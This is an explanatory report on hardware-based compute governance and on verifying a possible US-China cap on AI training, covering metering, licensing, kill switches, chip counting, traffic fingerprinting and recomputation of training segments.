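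A limit on how fast chips can communicate is vulnerable to changes in training methods. Ansari cites a proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment, to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take 13.5 minutes. The H100's fast links, which run at 900 gigabytes a second, could send them in less than a second. Conventional training exchanges a comparable amount of data every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractically slow. But volunteers and companies trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on scattered machines that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link of one gigabyte a second could send Llama's weights almost three times.

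It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the best models. Reinforcement learning is probably easier to spread across separate groups of chips, which can generate the attempts and need new weights only occasionally. Link limits also have a security problem that affects the other designs less. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips might be enough to connect groups that are supposed to be separate, whereas someone evading licences would have to defeat the protection on every chip.

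The four designs ask for different kinds of cooperation:

| Design | From the chipmaker | From the foundry | From the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metering | Firmware that protects the counters and the signing key | Nothing new if the existing counters are good enough | Signed reports from every registered chip |
| Offline licensing | A meter, a way to slow the chip, and fixed storage for the authority's public key | Faithful production of any new circuits | A new licence for each chip before the old one runs out |
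| FlexHEG | Access to the chip's data, either directly or through its network card | Production of the guarantee processors under outside scrutiny | Sealed hardware, regular updates and declared workloads |
| Link limits | Chips or switches that recognise approved partners | Faithful production of any new circuits | Fixed groups, and approval when a broken chip needs replacing |

### How ready the designs are

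Ansari sorted the published proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated how close each one is to use.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currently deployable | Systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud providers' usage records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Engineering work remains, but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing, FlexHEG |
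| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Link limits built into chips, approval of training runs by several parties |

Limits on link speed score lower than their simplicity suggests, partly because nobody has worked out what speed would prevent frontier training while still allowing other large scientific computations.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for checking an international treaty are the least mature. This mostly holds for the six mechanisms that Ansari puts at the core of treaty verification. Four of them, including metering, FlexHEG and off-switches, need years of research, but physical inspection and some controls on chipmaking equipment are deployable today. These maturity ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, so secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies could be further along.

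According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks as of April 2026, or tested either against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements but give no results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also calls FlexHEG conceptual and recommends working on offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel.

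Secure communication between chips has progressed faster than Ansari's review suggests. The review describes Nvidia's secure mode as unable to cover workloads on several GPUs, but Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells secure computing services, lists Blackwell systems that support up to eight GPUs in that mode. The cloud company Corvex claims to have used encrypted communication between GPUs in production since March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026). Both are vendors' claims, and eight GPUs is far fewer than the thousands used in a large training run.

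Like remote attestation, every design is weaker against an owner with physical access to the chip. Better firmware may be enough to stop a company that wants to avoid paperwork. A state could probably break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would probably be expensive. Ansari is more worried about a state inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, because the flaw would affect every chip in a production run.

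Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, because hardware that nobody can break into may be impossible to build. Inspectors would still have to visit and check the seals. Petrie and Aarne say that if a FlexHEG enforces rules, its enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an intruder can get around them. A false alarm would then disable a working chip. If each seal gave one false alarm every hundred years, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose 200 a year.

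### How long older chips would matter

As with security features added at the foundry, chips already in use would lack any new mechanism. If the world's installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires old chips, the share without the mechanism after t years is

share of older chips = 1 / g^t

If total computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, older chips would provide 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia, has computing power doubling every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Epoch's January 2026 estimate, a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, is probably the better guide because it covers all the major chip designers.

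| Annual growth | Share after one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 times | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Developers can begin replacing older chips with ones that have the mechanism only when chipmakers start selling them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would take one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. These estimates add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day chipmakers start work.

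Percentages alone understate the effect of a delay before the first sale, because companies keep buying ordinary chips in the meantime. If computing power kept growing 3.3 times a year, three years of design work would leave the world with 36 times as much unprotected computing power as today. Three years after that, those chips would make up only 3% of the total, but they would still provide the same amount of computing power, apart from breakdowns. A shortage of electricity or manufacturing capacity could slow this growth, but older chips would then keep a larger share for longer.

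O'Gara and colleagues therefore argue that methods that work on existing hardware are especially valuable. One option is new firmware, which the chip would accept only if the chipmaker had signed it. Another is to put the guarantee processor in the network card, through which a server exchanges data with the rest of the cluster. Amazon already plans to use its own network cards in Nvidia's large server racks, so replacing that part is practical for at least one big buyer. Both methods still require the owner to cooperate, and although a regulator could order American companies to install an update, a smuggler would ignore the order.

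Ansari argues that governments have limited time to impose such mechanisms because chip production is spreading beyond a few allied countries, and suggests they could lose the power to do so between about 2032 and 2036. So far, foundry market shares don't support the claim that production is spreading. The spread of training methods that need only slow links is a better reason to hurry, though it threatens link limits much more than it threatens licences.

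### The kill-switch debate

The best argument for controls inside chips is that they can be more precise than export controls. An export ban keeps chips from a hospital as well as a weapons laboratory in the same country. A licensing authority could keep the hospital's chips running if it knew which chips the hospital had. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to support such monitoring.

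Hardware checks could also be more private than the alternatives. An inspector verifying a developer's compute figure today would need detailed logs and perhaps the training code. A guarantee processor could confirm that the figure is below the limit and reveal nothing else. It could also prevent a forbidden training run, while an inspector or a court would usually act after the model was finished.

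Critics object to giving anyone the power to switch off a customer's chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls while keeping copies of the keys. A researcher found a serious flaw the following year, and the project failed. The comparison is fair for licensing, where one stolen or flawed key could compromise every chip. It applies much less well to metering, because nobody gains the power to stop a chip that only signs reports.

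If one government holds the licensing key, it could also misuse it. It might stop renewing licences for a country during a trade dispute, or for a company at home that has criticised its leaders. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject such an arrangement whatever its technical merits. The usual answer is to share control among several governments, but the effect depends on the number of signatures a licence needs. Suppose seven governments each hold a key:

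- If one signature is enough, any friendly government can keep a country's chips running, even if the other six think its training runs are dangerous.
- If a licence needs five signatures, any three governments can shut the chips down by refusing to sign.
- If it needs all seven, each government has its own kill switch.

Requiring more signatures thus makes it easier to stop any developer, whether dangerous or innocent. By contrast, requiring more signatures to change a FlexHEG's rules makes it harder for one government to impose a new restriction. But Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months to keep working. If so, a deadlock among the governments could also stop the chips.

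Updates also make it hard to rule out surveillance. Davidad's *flexHEG* presents the design as a way to secure chips without enabling covert surveillance, and the original plan included permanent limits on what later rules could require. Petrie and colleagues consider those limits probably infeasible in early versions. Without them, a chip that keeps its owner's work private today could receive a rule next year that makes it report to the authorities. Publishing the code would let the owner see the change, but the owner could not refuse it if the chip stops working without the update.

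Petrie and colleagues propose a partial remedy for abuse of licensing. A chip without a valid licence would still allow a basic set of uses, such as running in a small cluster or answering questions with an approved model. A hospital could then keep using its system even if its government fell out with the licensing authority. But mistakes in these permanent permissions would be difficult to correct, and a model that seemed harmless when it was approved might turn out to be dangerous.

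A licensing system could also fail by accident. If licences last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times, a two-week breakdown at the licensing authority would stop about 47% of the chips. With 180-day licences it would stop only about 8%, but the authority could take up to six months to cut off a smuggler. Having several independent offices issue licences could reduce the risk from a breakdown, though each office would need a key that a thief could steal.

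Some buyers may look for chips without these controls. Abroad, the main alternative is Huawei, which can't yet make enough chips to meet demand in China. American cloud companies have more choice, because Google, Amazon and others design their own processors. If a rule covered only Nvidia, it would push customers towards those chips. A rule for foundries would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't reach SMIC.

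For now, the case for metering is stronger than the case for off-switches. Metering could begin with firmware, would let regulators check compute figures they currently have to take on trust, and wouldn't let anyone turn off a data centre. Off-switches would give a great deal of power to whoever holds the keys, and they depend on hardware that nobody has tested against a determined opponent. They make most sense for sales that a government would otherwise forbid, since the buyer may prefer a chip with an off-switch to no chip, though some of those buyers would also have the strongest reasons to break the mechanism.

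## Checking an international agreement on AI training

Meters and licences inside a chip are useful only to someone who trusts the chip, and two rival states probably wouldn't. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe a report signed by an Nvidia chip, as would American inspectors if the chip were Huawei's. Switching to chips that both sides trust would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. An agreement that had to start soon would therefore depend on counting chips, watching them from outside and talking to the people who run them.

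### A cap on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold in California and New York law. Each declares its AI chips and its large training runs, and lets the other check these declarations. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 290,000 H100s about 100 days, or 80,000 H100s about a year, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

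A state that wanted to break the cap could give false figures for a declared training run, do undeclared work on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the method least likely to be noticed, so the agreement is about as reliable as its weakest check.

Most current proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and developers keep enough records to show how they trained those weights. Governments also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can stockpile untracked chips. The scheme is hard to apply to chips sold before the monitoring began, and the snapshots require trust in the chips' firmware.

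Later authors added checks that don't depend on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, recorders on network cables, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

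The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go well beyond a single cap on computation by limiting training runs above a "monitored" threshold to techniques on an approved list. This restriction would be much harder to check than a cap, because inspectors would need to know how a model was trained as well as how much computation it took.

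### Counting the chips

A count is possible because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and only three companies make nearly all the HBM. From their records and those of the chip designers and server makers, inspectors could work out how many chips a country should have:

chips to account for = chips delivered − chips re-exported − chips scrapped

The memory makers' records can help inspectors check how many chips were made. A B200 has eight stacks of HBM, so if the three companies delivered 8 million stacks for B200s, nobody can have made more than a million of them. Inspectors could then follow a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The two states would also have to agree on which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement.

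Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, since data centres can be hard to find and many small ones can work together. But China would need TSMC's records to check America's chip count, and TSMC would be unlikely to hand them over without the consent of Taiwan's government, which Beijing doesn't recognise. A neutral inspectorate that both sides accept might be able to collect the records instead.

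Smuggling is one of two big gaps in the count of chips in China. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled chips there at the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^27 operations in about 44 days if they all worked together. American officials can estimate how many chips smugglers took to China, but they don't know where the chips are, and the Chinese government may not know either. Owners who declared smuggled chips would expose their suppliers, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty.

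The other gap is China's own production. SMIC makes processor dies for Huawei, and TSMC's records don't cover them. American inspectors would need SMIC's records, including its yields. If SMIC made a million dies, it would have 400,000 working ones at a yield of 40% and 600,000 at a yield of 60%. The difference of 200,000 dies would by itself be enough to break the cap, even if Huawei needed two dies to match one H100.

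### Finding undeclared data centres

A state with undeclared chips still needs electricity to run them. The servers for 80,000 H100s draw about 102 megawatts, or 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. By comparison, Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect the heat from a site that size.

Satellite images can reveal a suspicious building, but not what the computers in it are doing. High power use isn't proof of AI training, because a weather centre or a chemistry laboratory may also use a lot of power around the clock. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training, and considers one necessary before regulators rely on the method.

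A state could also spread the chips across twenty sites with 4,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about five megawatts, no more than many ordinary commercial data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might be able to carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. A state might also build underground or under water. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks. They note that hiding a data centre is also risky, because few companies know how to build one under water and their staff might talk.

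### Inspections and compute accounting

Inspectors could make sure that nobody removes chips from declared sites by counting the chips, checking their serial numbers and installing tamper-evident cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, also compares buildings with their plans during construction. The same practice could reveal a hidden server room. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if both governments allowed them.

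The harder task is finding out what the chips are used for. In compute accounting, inspectors estimate the total computation the chips performed and subtract the portion that the owner declared and the inspectors verified. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run.

The share of its chips that a country needs to break the cap shrinks as its stock grows. If a country declares a million H100s, 80,000 of them are enough to break the cap in a year, so inspectors have to account for more than 92% of the computing. With 5 million H100s, they have to account for more than 98.4%. The count therefore has to become more precise every year as companies install more chips, unless the two states raise the cap.

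Power meters give only a rough estimate of how much computation an AI chip has done. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, and that there is no simple way to calculate the amount of computation from physical measurements. They expect checks from outside the chip to work best while a fairly large margin of error is acceptable, probably in the early years of an agreement.

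Inspectors could make an agreement on AI training easier to check by allowing only slow links between small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips. This limit would need only small changes to existing equipment and wouldn't require inspectors to see any code.

### Recording network traffic

A more direct check is to record the data that chips exchange. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues explain that manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to add them. Links between servers are easier to tap, but they carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A recorder would therefore have to keep a random sample or process the data immediately.

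Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway for all the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It works like this:

1. The gateway replaces the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as arbitrary numbers in its header, and sends the packets on at fixed times so that their timing can't carry a message either.
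2. It computes a fingerprint of the packets' contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared programs really produced them.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that the gateway uses. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

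The gateway is meant to stop the result of a secret computation from leaving the data centre through the cables. It can't prevent the computation itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the result out on a hard drive.

Some information could also leak through a model's ordinary answers, because small differences in how chips round numbers make the answers hard to reproduce exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token with current checking methods. In the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The leak would shrink if developers used software that gives the same answer every time. DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

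Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues cite faster devices that already perform some of its functions, and expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

### Recomputing a sample of the training

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and anything else needed to resume training. It also keeps the code and data it used in each segment between checkpoints. The inspectors choose some segments at random, repeat the declared steps from the earlier checkpoint, and see whether they arrive at the later one.

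The formula for random requests to return chips also applies here. If 1% of the segments are false and the inspectors check 300, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run. If the run has 30,000 segments of equal size, the inspectors repeat 1% of the computation. For a run at the cap, that is 10^25 operations, or about $14 million on H100s rented at two dollars an hour. With ten times as many segments, each a tenth as long, checking 300 would cost $1.4 million, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Thirty thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B already take up about 24 petabytes.

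Sampling is good at catching widespread fraud but is likely to miss a few false segments. If only 10 of the 30,000 are false, the same 300 checks have a 10% chance of finding one. A developer might create this situation by joining parts of different runs, so that only the segments at the joins are false. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also check every segment with tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

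The 95% also depends on several assumptions:

- **The developer can't change its records after it learns which segments the inspectors have chosen.** It could hand over fingerprints of all the checkpoints during the run, which would fix them without revealing the weights.
- **Every chip is logged.** If a state trains a second model on undeclared chips, none of its segments are in the sample, and the chance of detection is zero however many the inspectors check.
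- **A false segment fails the test.** If the inspectors recognise only half of the false segments they repeat, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.
- **An honest segment passes.** If rounding differences make 1% of honest segments fail, an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.

The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Inspectors who allow for larger differences will accuse fewer honest developers but miss more false segments. Using the same type of chip and the same software reduces the differences, but inspectors must then run the test on hardware that the other side may have designed. Imitating one chip on another would avoid this, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes around 10,000 times as much computing.

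A developer might also write training code that produces the expected checkpoints without doing the training. Baker and colleagues list many possible countermeasures but don't know which would be enough. Experiments by Choi and others in 2023 supported two of them: requiring the developer to start from verifiably random weights and to use its training data in a verifiably random order. The second doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, and developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

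### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People who know about a forbidden training run may report it even if the technical checks miss it. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. If 300 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a run.

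Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder for a government to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors. Interviews could also expose a violation by accident if employees' accounts don't match. These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes disclosure severely.

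Intelligence agencies can estimate how many chips another state has hidden without its permission, but their estimates may be too rough to establish whether it is complying. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* puts the median error in past estimates of hidden weapons at 15%, and suggests that the checks prototyped so far would do little to slow a state that had hidden even 5% of its chips.

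### What could start now

| Check | Works with installed chips? | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip count | Yes, but old sales are hard to reconstruct | Companies already have many of the records |
| Satellite images and power use | Yes | In use, but unreliable for small or hidden sites |
| Inspections and cameras | Yes | Could start as soon as both states agree |
| Recording network traffic | Yes, between servers or at the edge of a data centre | No hardware demonstration of the gateway |
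| Recomputing training segments | Yes, if the developer saves checkpoints | Limited experiments, and no test site that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Metering and licensing in the chip | Mostly no | Years of development |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they examined still need years of research. But they think engineers could design and test one kind of guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing mechanisms inside the chip, plus another four years for them to become common enough.

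Baker and colleagues don't give a total cost for their six layers. A precise system might require making and installing millions of sensors or recorders, one for every AI chip. Research has received far less money than that would cost. The grants they list for hardware mechanisms in 2024 and 2025 total between $6 million and $14 million, at most the cost of the recomputation described above. More funding for prototypes, and for people who try to break them, seems well worth it even if no agreement is in sight, because companies and domestic regulators could use many of the same tools.

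### Secrecy and breakout

Governments have good reasons to refuse such inspections. Repeating a training segment requires the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Some of the chips may also do military or intelligence work that neither state would show to a rival.

The usual proposal for checking training without exposing a model's weights is a test site that both sides guard. The inspecting state would provide and secure the computers, while the inspected state would control everything that leaves the building and might allow out only a pass or a fail. This would protect the weights if it worked, but each side would have to trust its guards to stop the other's best spies. Classified data centres are harder to check. If the two states exempted them, they would have to limit how many chips each centre could hold, because an exempt centre could otherwise hide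 a forbidden training run.

Sceptics also worry about breakout, in which a state obeys the agreement until it is ready to break it quickly. A country with a million declared H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months might arrive after the model was finished, and no penalty could undo the training. Continuous monitoring would give earlier warning, and slow links between groups of chips would force a cheating state to spend time rewiring its data centres in view of the monitoring cameras.

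The other state could respond by starting its own run, so the cheating state might gain a lead of only a month or two. That lead matters little if the model is only slightly better at writing software, but it could matter a lot if the model greatly speeds up AI research.

A fixed cap also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the rate Epoch's researchers estimated, then in a little over two years 8,000 H100s (drawing about ten megawatts) could take a year to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 operations today. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given ability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Two years could be very useful for that if governments used the time.

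### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel falls far short of a cap on training, because each side reports only what it chooses to and nobody inspects anything. But the two governments could use the dialogue to agree on a small joint experiment, such as recomputing part of a training run for a model that is already public, which would not put either side's secrets at risk.

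Employees of AI companies have written a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Those tools would probably need to include verification, because few companies or countries will slow down if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. In a 2025 interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote, Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

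Scher and Thiergart argue that US export controls make an agreement easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Together with very strong protection for model weights, the controls might make an agreement unnecessary for a while, because the United States could then govern the most advanced models through its own laws. But the controls also make an agreement harder by driving Chinese buyers to smugglers and to Huawei, which adds to the chips that nobody outside China can count. A licensed sale leaves a record of the chip and its first owner, though it also gives China more computing power for a breakout.
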